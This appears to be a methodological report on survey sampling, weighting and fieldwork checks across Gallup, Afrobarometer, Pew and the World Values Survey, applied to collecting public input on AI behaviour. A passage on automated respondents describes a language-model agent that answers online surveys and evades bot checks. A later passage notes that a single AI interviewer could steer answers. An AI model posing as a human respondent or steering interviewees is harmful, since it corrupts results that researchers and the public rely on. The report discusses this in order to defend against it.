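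At the threshold, a phone survey may miss a fifth of the population. If people without a phone differ from everyone else by 20 percentage points on a question about AI, the survey's estimate will be off by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which is more than the sampling error of a simple random sample of 1,000. People without phones are likely to be poorer, older and more rural, and a question about whether chatbots should replace staff at a government office may matter a lot to them.

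The COVID-19 pandemic forced Gallup to switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, and it surveyed 116 countries and areas in 2020 (Gallup, 2021, *What Gallup Is Learning About Polling the World in a Pandemic*). In its methodology, Gallup describes those samples as nationally representative of adults, but also states that the frame represented adults with access to a phone. In countries where few people have phones, these populations differ. An apparent change in opinion between 2019 and 2020 may therefore partly reflect a change in who could answer. Most of the affected countries returned to face-to-face interviews in 2022.

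Probability-based panels are another option where few people answer phone surveys. The organiser recruits people at random, by phone or post, and then surveys the same people repeatedly. Pew surveyed 1,829 people through such a panel in Australia in 2025. Fieldwork took two weeks, and 99% of respondents answered online. Gallup now uses its own panel in the United States, although it still interviews the members by telephone. For a developer that wants people to read and compare chatbot answers, an online panel is probably the most practical random sample, but only some countries have one.

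### How frames go wrong

Most sampling frames become less accurate as they age. Surveys in low- and middle-income countries since 2000 used frames that were seven years old on average, according to *Gridded population survey sampling* (Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues, 2020). One survey in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used a 30-year-old frame. Some countries have no recent census from which to build a frame. Afghanistan has not held a full census since 1979, nor has Somalia since 1987, according to *Using gridded population and quadtree sampling units to support survey sample design*.

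An outdated census can bias a sample without researchers noticing. Suppose two districts each had 200 households at the last census, and one has since grown to 1,000. If selection is based on that census, both districts have the same chance of being chosen, and interviewers do ten interviews in each district they visit. A household in the larger district is then only a fifth as likely to be interviewed as one in the other. New arrivals and poorer families often live in such fast-growing districts, so the survey underrepresents them. Weighting the results to the same census will not reveal the problem.

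Some people are missing from the sampling frame. Lebanon's household list lacked 67,000 of 877,000 households, or 7.6%, and the gaps were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. If support for a rule were 70% in the missing households and 40% everywhere else, the survey would understate national support by about 2.3 points. That is tolerable for a national figure, but the survey would provide almost no information about those two places. Lebanon's documentation also defines the survey population inconsistently, as residents over 18 in one place, Lebanese citizens in another, and adults over 21 in the instructions for choosing a respondent.

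Myanmar's design had a less obvious gap. Its team selected village tracts, which are groups of villages, and then sent interviewers to the main village of each one. The country has 13,240 tracts and 70,838 villages, so about four villages in five could enter the sample only as substitutes, if at all. Strictly speaking, the survey was therefore not a probability sample. People in the smaller villages may well have poorer roads and phone signals, which would matter for questions about technology.

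The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that the national team left out the island of Jeju because, by the team's account, less than 1% of the population lives there. Even if islanders differed from other Koreans by 30 points, including them would move the national result by only 0.3 of a point. Such omissions become a problem when an AI developer wants to hear from minorities. In Canada, Pew leaves out the three territories, which have few people but include Nunavut, where most residents are Inuit.

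Survey teams usually check a sample by comparing it with census figures, which catches some faults. Mexico's sample, for example, differed from the population by up to 4.9 percentage points in its education categories. But the comparison is much weaker when interviewers have been trying to match those figures, as they did in South Korea. The South Korean team reported a difference of one point in each age group, and the shares for its three age groups add up to 103%.

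Better checks use characteristics for which the survey set no targets. Thomson and colleagues describe a survey in Kathmandu that tried two ways of finding households. In some areas, a separate team listed households first, during short visits. In others, the interviewers listed households themselves and spent longer with residents, and they found more people living alone and more households of unrelated people. Too few households like these is therefore a warning sign, as is an unexpectedly low share of renters or recent arrivals.

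### Sampling from a population grid

Where the census is too old or too coarse, researchers can use estimates of how many people live in each small square of a map. The squares range from about 30 metres to a kilometre across. Most such datasets start from an official count and spread it over the squares. If a district has 10,000 inhabitants, for example, a model might use satellite images, roads and other mapped features to assign 40 people to a square full of houses and almost none to a square of forest, keeping the district total at 10,000. In a newer approach that doesn't need a full census, researchers count people in a sample of small areas and predict the rest from the type of settlement.

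Gallup has used this method, although little about its use is public. Thomson and colleagues list ten national Gallup surveys from 2017 to 2019, based on information from a Gallup employee. Each covered 1,000 to 4,000 households. Two were in Colombia, and the others were in Tanzania, Uganda, Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya, Ghana, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. Gallup also ran gridded surveys in Greece, Italy and Slovenia. Its teams took 100-metre squares from the free WorldPop dataset and merged them into larger ones of, for example, 200 or 500 metres, depending on population density. They selected squares with probability proportional to size and used satellite images to choose a central starting point for the interviewers' walk. Gallup's current description of face-to-face sampling does not mention grids, so it is unclear how widely it uses them now.

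The method's main weakness is that nobody knows how accurate the population estimates for individual squares are. Datasets that spread an official count across squares are least accurate where the count is worst, which is where surveyors need them most. They sometimes place residents in airports and factories. Datasets that place people only in visible settlements tend to miss small villages, while those that allow people everywhere put too many in the countryside. Survey designers can also add errors. In one group of 13 surveys, they skipped kilometre squares with fewer than 250 people to make fieldwork easier, which may have biased the sample towards denser areas.

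IDinsight's *Grid-based sampling in practice* reports that trials in India, the Philippines and Zambia were much harder and more expensive than the research organisation had expected, partly because the maps were less accurate. It still recommends grids where detailed census data are unavailable. It seems right for a developer to do the same, using a recent census if there is one and a grid if the alternative is a count from decades ago. The two can also be combined, as in a 2017 survey of Somalia that used gridded estimates to update old census counts in cities and sampled grid squares in rural areas.

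### What a developer can use as a frame

A developer's list of accounts is a good sampling frame only for account holders. It misses all non-users and some people who use the chatbot without logging in, through an employer's account, or inside another company's app.

The practical way to find non-users is to sample the whole population and ask people whether they use AI. If 30% do, a developer needs about 1,430 interviews to reach 1,000 non-users. If 65% do, as in the Spanish survey mentioned earlier, it needs about 2,860. The extra interviews are useful because they show what share of the population uses AI, which the developer must know to combine the two groups. The developer can buy telephone samples from commercial suppliers, as Gallup does, or use randomly recruited panels, which research companies sell access to in many countries. Where phone coverage is low, it would have to pay a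 fieldwork company to work from a census or a grid. It should ask that company to document the frame, each sampling stage and the chances of selection, as the World Values Survey asks of its national teams.

None of this produces a list of everyone an AI system affects, and no organisation could compile one. A survey doesn't need to list a whole country, but one with 100 areas of 100 to 300 households each would still have to list 10,000 to 30,000 households before the first interview. At ten minutes per household, that is roughly 1,700 to 5,000 hours in a single country. People in institutions and people without homes would need separate lists, drawn up from prisons, care homes and shelters.

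People affected by a particular use of AI can be easier to find, because the organisation that uses the system often has their names. An employer that sorts job applications with a chatbot knows who applied. Many of those applicants would not appear in a general survey, or would not know that a chatbot had read their application. The employer could invite a random sample of applicants to answer the developer's questions without giving the developer their names. The developer would then have a proper sampling frame for that one group, provided enough employers took part and did not choose which applicants to ask.

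## Choosing respondents, checking interviews and weighting the answers

Once a survey team has a sampling frame, it still has to select individual people from across the country who are willing to be interviewed. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) has instructions for every step, even which direction interviewers should walk, so its standard sample of 1,200 people is a convenient example.

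### From the country to the doorstep

The team first divides 150 census enumeration areas among its strata, usually the urban and rural parts of each province, in proportion to population. If the towns of one province hold 10% of the country's adults, they get 15 areas. Where the team has population counts, it then draws areas within each stratum with probability proportional to their population.

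In large countries, rural areas can be so far apart that interviewers spend whole days travelling. The survey team may then pick districts first, then two areas within each, so that 120 rural areas require trips to only 60 districts. This makes the results somewhat less precise, because people in two areas of the same district tend to be more alike than people at opposite ends of a province. Afrobarometer advises against this shortcut in small countries such as Lesotho, Malawi and Benin.

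Interviewers complete eight interviews in each area. If the supervisor can get a list of every household in the area, they use random numbers to pick eight, and the interviewers go straight to those. Without a list, the supervisor lays a ruler along two edges of a map, takes a random number for each edge, and sends the team to the point with those coordinates. If there is no map either, the supervisor sketches one with the help of a local councillor or someone else who knows the area.

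The four interviewers follow a random route from the start point. One walks towards the sun, one away from it, and the other two at right angles to them. Each stops at the fifth household, counting both sides of the road, and then at the tenth household after that. In a block of flats, they begin on the top floor and work down. If there are no more than 20 households within walking distance, the supervisor leaves one interviewer there and drives the others to the next settlement, so that the eight interviews don't all come from one hamlet.

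Gallup uses a similar method for face-to-face surveys. It usually conducts 1,000 interviews across 100 to 125 areas, or eight to ten per area. A supervisor chooses the starting address before the interviewer arrives.

### Choosing one person in the household

Afrobarometer defines a household as people who eat from the same pot. Interviewers alternate between men and women. After interviewing a man, an interviewer enters the first names of all the adult women citizens in the next household, including any who are out but will be back that day, and a tablet picks one at random. Until the sixth round, interviewers made this selection themselves. The change removed the temptation to interview whoever opened the door because that was easiest.

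If the woman selected for an Afrobarometer interview is out, the interviewer makes an appointment and comes back once, later the same day. If she is still unavailable, the interviewer moves to the next household and starts the selection again rather than interviewing someone else in her home. Gallup's interviewers make up to three visits to a household before giving up on it. They list everybody aged 15 and over, men and women together, and a tablet chooses from the full list. Afrobarometer therefore gets equal numbers of men and women by design, while Gallup has to correct any imbalance afterwards.

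### The telephone version

Telephone surveys use random dialing by computer instead of areas, start points and routes. On landlines, Gallup's interviewer asks for the person aged 15 or over who has the next birthday, or lists the household's members and lets the computer choose one. Gallup describes this step only for landlines, presumably because it treats a mobile phone as belonging to one person. The birthday question is quicker and less intrusive than listing everyone, but Hubbard and colleagues cite evidence from the European Social Survey that a full list gives a better balance of men and women.

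Face-to-face samples are often drawn in clusters of neighbours to reduce travel. A telephone sample doesn't need clusters, so it is usually more precise than a face-to-face sample of the same size. Telephone interviews have to be shorter, though. Gallup interviews last about 30 minutes by telephone and an hour in person.

In Benin and the Gambia, Afrobarometer has also tried calling people it had already interviewed face to face, using telephone numbers they had agreed to share during those interviews. This could suit a developer that wants several rounds of input from the same people. The original selection was random, and the team already knows each person's age, education and earlier opinions, so it can check how those who do not pick up differ from those who do.

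### What clustering costs in precision

A few steps of algebra lead to the formula that Gallup uses for the cost of clustering. Suppose that each answer has a variance of σ² and that any two answers from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The sum of m answers then has a variance of mσ² from the individual answers, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because the answers tend to move together. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

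variance = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The average of m unrelated people would have a variance of σ²/m, so the part in brackets is the design effect from clustering:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is about 0 if neighbours are no more alike than any two residents of the country, and 1 if they always give the same answer. If a country is evenly split on a statement and ρ is 0.05, a person whose neighbour agrees with it has a 52.5% chance of agreeing too. With eight interviews per cluster, even this small ρ raises the variance by 35%.

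The margin of ±2.8 percentage points that Afrobarometer states for 1,200 interviews is the figure for a simple random sample. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.35 and the margin grows to 2.8 × √1.35, or about ±3.3 points. The margin depends on ρ, which differs from question to question:

| ρ | Design effect with 8 interviews per cluster | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
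| 0 | 1.00 | 1,200 | ±2.8 |
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 1,053 | ±3.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 889 | ±3.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 706 | ±3.7 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 500 | ±4.4 |

These margins still leave out the effect of unequal weights and of picking two areas per district. ρ would probably be high for a question about whether the local phone signal is good enough for a chatbot, because neighbours share the signal, and low for a question about how polite a chatbot should be.

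The European Social Survey (2014), an academic survey program with strict sampling rules, warns that interviewers can also raise ρ. If one person conducts every interview in a cluster, their tone and habits make the answers more alike. Afrobarometer reduces this problem by dividing each cluster among four interviewers. It has also cut the number of interviews per cluster to four in some countries, such as South Africa. The number of interviews to conduct in each cluster depends on the budget for travel.

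### Fixing the effective sample size in advance

Afrobarometer sets the number of interviews and accepts the resulting precision, while the World Values Survey sets the precision each national sample must reach. In its seventh wave, the World Values Survey usually required an effective sample of 1,200, but it required 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China, Russia and Brazil. Each national team had to describe its sampling frame and every sampling stage on a form, and calculate how many people it would need to approach and interview. The program's scientific advisory committee reviewed the design before the team hired a fieldwork company or started collecting data.

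The European Social Survey provides a worked example of that calculation. Its target is an effective sample of 1,500, and the example has ten interviews per cluster and a ρ of 0.05, so the design effect from clustering is 1.45. The team can only sample addresses, which means that a person who lives with three other adults has a quarter of the chance of someone who lives alone. Correcting for that adds a factor of about 1.2. The steps are then:

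1. Combined design effect: 1.2 × 1.45 = 1.74
2. Interviews needed: 1,500 × 1.74 = 2,610
3. Addresses needed, if 70% of eligible people respond and 3% of addresses turn out to be ineligible: 2,610 / (0.70 × 0.97) = 3,844

A country that could sample directly from a population register, with no clusters, would need 1,500 interviews and 2,210 names for the same precision.

The World Values Survey's rule is better in principle, but its review did not always enforce it. The World Values Survey Association gives a target of 1,200 adults for South Korea, which used a two-stage sample, and reports 1,200 interviews in Guatemala. These figures, like those in the Lebanese and Myanmar designs, are actual interviews, not effective sample sizes. If the design effect was 1.35, South Korea would have needed 1,620 interviews. A developer that adopts the rule should therefore ask its contractor to recalculate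 the design effect from the finished data, and agree beforehand on what happens if the effective sample falls short.

### Weighting the answers

Weighting starts with each person's chance of being selected. Someone with half the average chance should count twice as much. Afrobarometer illustrates its calculation with a survey of 2,000 Ugandans from an adult population of about 10.7 million, which makes the average chance 1 in 5,367.

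One respondent lived in an urban area with 3,219 adults, eight of whom took part, so the chance of selection within the area was 8/3,219. The sampled areas in that stratum together held 9.6% of its adults. Multiplying 8/3,219 by 9.6% gives a chance of about 1 in 4,180, somewhat higher than the average of 1 in 5,367, so this person's weight is 4,180/5,367, or 0.78. By the same method, another respondent, in a rural area with 1,106 adults, had a chance of about 1 in 1,250 and a weight of 0.23. The urban respondent's answers count more than three times as much as the rural respondent's.

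Within a stratum, the published formula gives more weight to people from larger areas. That is right if every area had the same chance of selection. But under sampling with probability proportional to size, larger areas are more likely to be selected, which already makes up for the smaller chance of each person in them, so the formula would count large areas too heavily. The formula also has no term for household size, although Afrobarometer says that some of its national surveys correct for it. Anyone who downloads the data could usefully compare the results with and without the weights.

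The next step makes the sample match the population on age, sex and education. Gallup adjusts for sex and age everywhere, and for education or socioeconomic status where it has reliable figures. Suppose people under 35 make up 40% of a country's adults but only 30% of the sample. Each younger respondent gets a weight of 40/30, or 1.33, and each older one gets 60/70, or 0.86. If 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group favour a rule about chatbots, the raw result is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%, and the weighted result is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. To match several characteristics at once, a computer can adjust for sex, then age, then education, and repeat the cycle until the sample matches the population on all three.

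The order matters because these adjustments start from the selection weights. Correcting for household size last would upset the age balance already achieved. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* describes a longer sequence for its American panel. Each member starts with a weight based on their chance of being recruited. Pew adjusts this weight to population figures, then corrects it for the member's chance of being invited to that particular survey. After the interviews, Pew adjusts the weights to population figures again and caps the largest and smallest 1%, so that a few people don't have an outsized influence on the results.

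Afrobarometer's weighting protocol does not adjust for age or education. Alternating interviews between men and women balances the sample by sex. But if young men are harder to find at home, the sample will contain too many older men, and the weights will not correct this.

Weighting answers by age and education helps least when people's reasons for not responding are related to the question. Someone who distrusts technology may refuse a survey about AI, and giving more weight to other people of the same age does not represent that person's views.

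### Combining countries

For results that combine several countries, Afrobarometer provides a second weight that treats all national samples as if they were the same size. Without it, a country with 2,400 interviews would influence the combined figure twice as much as one with 1,200.

When Afrobarometer combines results across countries, its weight makes each country count equally, whatever its population. Suppose 30% of people support a proposal in a country of 100 million adults, and 70% support it in a country of one million. Afrobarometer's weight gives a combined figure of 50%, while weighting by population gives 30.4%. Equal weighting is suitable for describing what happens in a typical country, which is often what political scientists want to know. A developer that has to choose one default behaviour for everyone would probably want weights based on population, because otherwise each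 person in the small country would count a hundred times as much as each person in the large one. The developer could also publish both figures. If they favour different defaults, that is a good reason to consider letting the behaviour vary by country.

### Bias in random routes

Analysts usually assume that a random route gives every household in an area the same chance of selection. Bauer (2014), in *Selection Errors of Random Route Samples*, tested that assumption in Kösching, a small Bavarian town with 2,480 households. He used three sets of routing rules, two from the market research companies TNS Infratest and GfK and one from a textbook. He then simulated every possible route by computer, starting once from each address. The simulation excluded interviewers' mistakes and cheating, so any bias came from the rules themselves.

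Under the textbook rule, interviewers turn right at the first junction, left at the next, and so on. With an interview at every fifth household and 20 interviews per route, 581 of the town's households (23%) had no chance of selection. Another 173 had more than three times the chance they should have had. Among households that could be selected, the highest chance was over 400 times the lowest. The alternating turns led many routes onto the same streets, where they eventually went round in circles. The TNS Infratest rule did only slightly better. All three sets of rules produced selection chances that were far from equal, and two created systematic bias.

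Bauer's result matters because the favoured streets differ from the others. A follow-up study, *Biases in random route surveys* (Bauer, 2016), found the largest errors in characteristics connected with where households are located, and traced some of the error to the choice of starting points. Researchers who compare a sample with census figures on age and sex would easily miss these errors, because a route that favours a street of new villas can still produce the right share of women.

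It is unclear how far the results apply to Afrobarometer. Bauer found that longer routes were worse, and his simulated interviewers passed 100 households, while Afrobarometer's pass only 15. But Afrobarometer's teams start near a landmark such as a school or a water source, and homes close to landmarks probably differ from those at the edge of a village. There seems to be no similar simulation for an African town or for Gallup's routing rules, although Bauer names the Gallup World Poll as a major user of random routes.

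Hubbard and colleagues classify random routes as non-probability sampling for this reason. The European Social Survey accepts them only reluctantly, and only when one person walks the route and records the addresses, the office receives the list, and somebody else does the interviews. This stops interviewers from skipping houses they would rather avoid, but it does not correct the unequal chances of selection that the route creates. The GfK rule also recorded households before choosing among them, and their chances were still very unequal. Wójcik has proposed a formula for weights that would correct for this, and discussed it using a tourism survey in Poland. Where the budget allows, it is better to list every household in the area and choose from that list.

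### People who are out or refuse

Afrobarometer reaches its 1,200 interviews by replacing households where the selected person can't be interviewed. If the person refuses, the interviewer counts ten more households along the route. If the person is still away at the second visit, the interviewer tries the household next door. These replacements keep the sample at its planned size but overrepresent people who are easy to find.

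Most interviews take place between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when many people are at work. Afrobarometer notes that men are particularly hard to find in towns on weekdays, so it tells teams to include a weekend day there. Interviewers list the names only of people who will return that day, so anyone away for the night is left off. If a survey misses these hard-to-find people, and they make up 25% of adults and differ by 12 points from everyone else, the result will be off by 3 points, however large the sample.

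The European Social Survey aims for a response rate of at least 70% and forbids teams from replacing selected people who don't take part. Teams also can't send extra invitations to places where they expect few people to respond. If only a third of people in big cities answer, inviting twice as many gives the right number of city interviews, but they all still come from the third who are willing to answer. The rule encourages teams to spend their money on more visits to the people they have already selected.

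Response rates can also be misleading when a survey has several stages. In a Pew survey of March 2025, 89% of the invited panel members took part, but the cumulative response rate across all stages was 3%, the same as in Pew's February 2026 survey. Developers that survey their own regular testers or a commercial panel often have only the equivalent of the 89% figure, which is little evidence of how well the panel represents anyone else.

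### Invented interviews

Interviewers can save time by making up answers instead of visiting households. Afrobarometer's main defence against this is the back-check. Before the team leaves an area, the supervisor picks one of the eight interviews done there at random, returns to the household and repeats some of the questions.

If an interviewer invents one interview in every area, each invented interview has a 1 in 8 chance of being checked. The chance that at least one is checked is 1 − (7/8)^5 = 49% after five areas and 1 − (7/8)^10 = 74% after ten. This makes regular cheating risky, but an occasional invention will probably go unnoticed. To protect confidentiality, Afrobarometer does not record full names or addresses, so the supervisor relies on the interviewer to point out the right house, which weakens the check. Supervisors can at least compare the house's location with the GPS coordinates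 on the tablet.

A staff member in each country also checks the incoming tablet data every day to see how long interviews take, when they start, and whether several seem to overlap. Software flags interviews that are unusually short or long. Gallup requires its contractors to check a share of interviews by accompanying the interviewer, contacting the respondent again, or listening to a recording. If the regional director still suspects a problem, Gallup may collect new data.

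### The dispute over near-duplicates

In 2016 Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed a test for fabricated interviews that needs only the finished data. Someone faking interviews may copy a real one and change a few answers, so the test compares each respondent with everyone else in the same survey and treats a match on more than 85% of the questions as a likely sign of duplication. When they applied it to about 1,000 international surveys, nearly one in five had a worrying share of such matches.

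Pew Research Center, which commissions surveys in many of the same countries, disputed the test that year. It argued that honest interviews can also match closely, depending on the number of questions and possible answers, the sample size and how much people in the country agree with each other.

Honest interviews can look like duplicates when most people share the same opinions. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions on which opinion splits evenly. Two unrelated people will agree on about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5, so a match on more than 85 is practically impossible by chance. If instead 90% of people give the same answer on each question, the chance that two people agree on any one question is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They will match on about 82 of the 100, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and nearly a fifth of all pairs will match on more than 85. In a sample of 1,000,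 almost everyone would have a "duplicate" without any cheating.

Real surveys are somewhere in between, and answers to related questions are correlated, which makes close matches more common. Pew's objection to a fixed threshold therefore seems right. But the surveys that Kuriakose and Robbins flagged may still contain fabricated interviews, since both fabrication and consensus would produce a high match rate. Where the matches occur is more informative. If 30 near-identical records come from one interviewer within a few days, and each interview took 15 minutes, the team should revisit those households. If the matches are spread evenly over the country, consensus is the more likely explanation.

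### Automated respondents

Online surveys have no interviewers who could cheat, but people can now use AI to answer them automatically. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built on a language model that fills in questionnaires by itself, with answers as coherent and plausible as a person's. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested it against a wide range of checks that researchers use to screen out bots and careless people. It went undetected 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

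His experiment shows what such a tool can do, but not how many respondents in today's online panels are automated. A small number could change a result. If 460 of 1,000 real respondents favour a rule, adding 81 fake ones who all favour it turns 46% support into a majority, though the fakes make up only 7.5% of the new total. Paid surveys give people a reason to automate their answers, and a consultation on how AI systems should behave could also attract groups that want a particular outcome.

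The usual checks were designed to catch careless people. In its March 2025 survey, Pew looked for respondents who left many questions blank or always chose the first or last option, and removed three of more than 3,600. A language model would not make those mistakes. Pew's recruitment protects it better, because people can join its panel only after receiving a letter at a randomly chosen address. Someone who wanted to add 81 fake members would need to control 81 such addresses. A panel open to volunteers lacks this barrier. But random recruitment cannot stop a genuine panel member from asking a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire.

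### What an online or chat-based collection can copy

A developer has no villages to visit, but most of the steps have an online equivalent.

| Step or check | Online or chat-based version | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Share out invitations by country, region and language | Well, if the developer knows where its users live |
| Random choice of person | Invite a random sample of accounts | Well for users, not at all for non-users |
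| Repeat visits | Send reminders on different days and report the response rate | Well |
| Effective sample size | Set a target and have outside experts review the design first | Well |
| Weighting by selection chances | Keep a record of who had which chance of an invitation | Only for random samples |
| Weighting by age, sex and education | Ask for these details in the survey | Well, but it cannot repair an opt-in sample |
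| Back-check | Have a person call one in eight respondents | Partly, because respondents must share a phone number |
| Flags for speed and duplicates | Log response times and compare answers | Easily, but language models can evade them |

The cheapest improvement would be to invite users at random instead of issuing an open invitation. If Anthropic invited 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai users to its next round of interviews, reminded them twice and got 2,000 interviews, it would have a margin of error of about ±2.2 points and a known response rate of 40%. It could also compare those 2,000 with the other 3,000 using data it already has, such as how often they use the product, to see whether enthusiasts were overrepresented and weight the answers accordingly. An account with months of normal use is also less likely to be a fake created for the survey.

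The clustering formula also applies to ratings. In OpenAI's consultation, each participant judged several prompts. A person who dislikes cautious answers will probably mark them down on every prompt, so each person is a cluster, like a group of neighbours in an interview survey. If 1,000 people each rate 20 responses and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 20,000 ratings are worth about 4,200 independent ones. More ratings per person still help cover more prompts, but a margin of error based on 20,000 would be far too narrow.

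Interviewer effects are harder to detect in chat-based surveys if a single AI model conducts every interview. When a survey employs 40 human interviewers, analysts can compare their results and notice that one of them gets unusually agreeable answers. Any tendency a single model has to steer people affects all the interviews in the same direction, with no other interviewer for comparison. A developer could split the sample at random between two models, or two versions of the instructions, and see whether the answers differ. Human interviewers could also take a small random share, which would be especially useful when the questions concern the developer's own chatbot.

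Checking that respondents are human is the hardest part to copy. Afrobarometer's supervisors go back to the house and ask for the person's age and education again. A developer with 2,000 online interviews could have staff telephone a random 250 respondents and ask the same things, along with one or two of the original questions. A call gives less certainty than a visit because software can imitate a voice, and some people will refuse to give a number. If a question could change how a system behaves for millions of people, it would be safer to also ask it face to face of a few hundred randomly selected people and compare the answers before relying on the online result.

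## When a country or region cannot be surveyed

The procedures described so far assume that interviewers can reach every sampled location. All four programs have places they cannot survey or choose not to. A survey team's options for filling such a gap depend on its cause. Phone interviews avoid dangerous roads, for example, but they may not help if a government has forbidden the survey.

### Why places drop out

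In Gallup's early records, war and insecurity are the most common reasons for not surveying an area. In its first World Poll surveys, labelled 2005–2006, Gallup left out parts of at least a dozen countries because they were too dangerous. It omitted eastern Chad, where about 20% of Chadians lived, because of fighting near the border with Sudan. It also omitted Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova with about 13% of the country's population, and northern Uganda, where rebels were active and about 10% of Ugandans lived.

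War can also distort a survey in places that interviewers do reach. In Burkina Faso, displacement skewed the sample so much that Afrobarometer could not merge the results with those of 38 other countries, according to its *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). An outdated census is probably part of the problem, since people have left villages for towns.

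Governments can also block surveys. Niger's military rulers prevented Afrobarometer from working there in its tenth round, which ran from January 2024 to September 2025. Jallov, Noren and Matsinhe (2025), in *End-of-Term Evaluation of Afrobarometer's regional program 2023-2025*, written for Sweden's aid agency, instead attribute the suspension in Niger to security, as they do those in Ethiopia and Sudan. Afrobarometer's own account, that the government stopped the work, is more specific and seems more reliable. The reason matters because a survey team can plan around danger by waiting for calmer months, but can only negotiate if the government refuses a permit.

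Afrobarometer's surveys still exclude Africa's most closed and authoritarian regimes, according to its 2022 survey manual. In 2025 its staff studied whether they could work in Eritrea, Rwanda, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They are also watching for a chance to survey Algeria, Burundi and Egypt again.

China allows surveys for foreign clients only if they go through licensed local firms and obtain official approval. Pew interviewed people in mainland China for its Global Attitudes Survey until 2016. Gallup interviewed 3,730 people there face to face in 2006, but by 2025 it was using the commercial opt-in panels described earlier. The World Values Survey, whose national teams are mostly local academics, still included China in its seventh wave.

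Sometimes a survey covers a country but omits a question there. In its tenth round, Afrobarometer asked people how free they felt to join any political organisation, except in Eswatini. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) notes the omission but does not explain it. Eswatini is a monarchy where political parties cannot contest elections, so the question was probably sensitive there. Even when a question is asked, people may not answer candidly. Only 7% of people in Congo-Brazzaville and 8% in Comoros told Afrobarometer they felt completely free to say what they think, and some of the others may have been guarded in that answer too.

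A peaceful and open country can still go unsurveyed if nobody is available to do the work. The World Values Survey depends on finding an investigator who can raise the money, and cuts in American aid disrupted some of Afrobarometer's national partners in 2025. Recruiting a partner can close such a gap fairly quickly. Afrobarometer's *Annual report 2024* describes the search for partners in Chad, Comoros and Guinea-Bissau, and all three joined the tenth round.

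Remote areas are hard to survey mostly because of cost. Gallup's methodology allows it to leave out thinly populated areas and places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. In 2006 it left out remote rural areas with about 10% of the population of Laos. It left out 35% of Madagascar's population, though that figure combines unsafe areas with unreachable ones. Afrobarometer has sometimes interviewed extra people in thinly populated regions instead, including Kenya's Northeastern Province, which Gallup left out in 2006 because of insecurity.

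Some of Gallup's largest early gaps in coverage had little to do with access. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it interviewed only nationals and Arab expatriates, probably partly because it conducted the interviews only in Arabic. This excluded nearly half of adults in Saudi Arabia and more than half in the United Arab Emirates. An AI developer that offers its questions in only a few languages can create an equally large gap without noticing, because there is no war or border to make the gap obvious.

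### How many countries did Afrobarometer miss?

It can be hard to tell from a country count what a survey is missing, as Afrobarometer's tenth round shows. When the round began, Afrobarometer (2024) aimed to cover about 42 countries, but its later financial report for 2024 gives the goal as 40. When the round ended, Afrobarometer counted 38 completed countries, while Jallov and colleagues reported 39 of a planned 40.

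The extra country in the evaluation is almost certainly Burkina Faso, which Afrobarometer surveyed but kept separate. Adding Sudan, Ethiopia and Niger to those 39 gives 42, which matches the original plan. Afrobarometer had therefore suspended work in three countries and could not combine the sample from a fourth with the others, although "39 of 40" suggests that only one country was missing. The evaluation says that teams carried out some regional surveys instead, but not where.

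The number of countries covered also doesn't show how many people are left out. Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo are three of the four most populous countries in Africa, and none of them is among the 38. Closed and war-torn countries are also more likely to be missing. Okello and colleagues report that 65% of people across the 38 countries feel at least somewhat free to say what they think, so the figure for the whole continent is probably lower.

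Developers face a similar problem when they report how many countries their participants come from. A count of 64 or 159 countries would be more informative if they also reported how many countries they tried to cover and what share of the world's people live in the ones they missed.

### Leaving an area out, replacing it or surveying part of the country

The simplest response is to leave the area out and report the omission. Afrobarometer asks its national partners to record the reason for any exclusion and the total population excluded, preferably by region and by urban or rural status. Any exclusion because of conflict then appears in the technical report published with the data. However, the survey no longer represents the whole country, and people who reuse the results may not read the technical report.

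The team can also replace the dangerous area with a safer one. Afrobarometer decides case by case whether to exclude areas of conflict or replace them, and national teams must consult their regional coordinators.

Suppose a province has 20 of the 150 areas in a sample, and five of them are unsafe. If the team drops the five, it loses 40 of its 1,200 interviews, and the gap is visible. If it replaces them with five safe areas in the same province, it gets all 1,200 interviews and the province keeps its correct share of the sample. But this assumes that people in the safe areas think like those in the unsafe ones. Dropping the five areas and giving the other 15 more weight relies on the same assumption, but substitution makes it harder to see because the sample looks complete. Substitution therefore seems acceptable only if the team stays within the same province and publishes a list of every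 replaced area.

A third possibility is to survey part of the country and state that the result covers only that part. Gallup's 2006 survey of Cuba consisted of 1,000 interviews in Havana and Santiago, which represented about a third of the population. The margin of error for the two cities was a reasonable ±3.2 percentage points. But the data file lists the survey under "Cuba", and someone who downloads only the national figures could easily miss the note beside it. Afrobarometer offers a safer model by keeping Burkina Faso out of its 38-country averages.

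### Waiting

Postponing a survey lets a program keep its usual method. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Afrobarometer suspended face-to-face fieldwork in more than 18 countries between April and October 2020, then resumed it and finished in August 2021. Only Madagascar, where cases stayed high, dropped out of that round.

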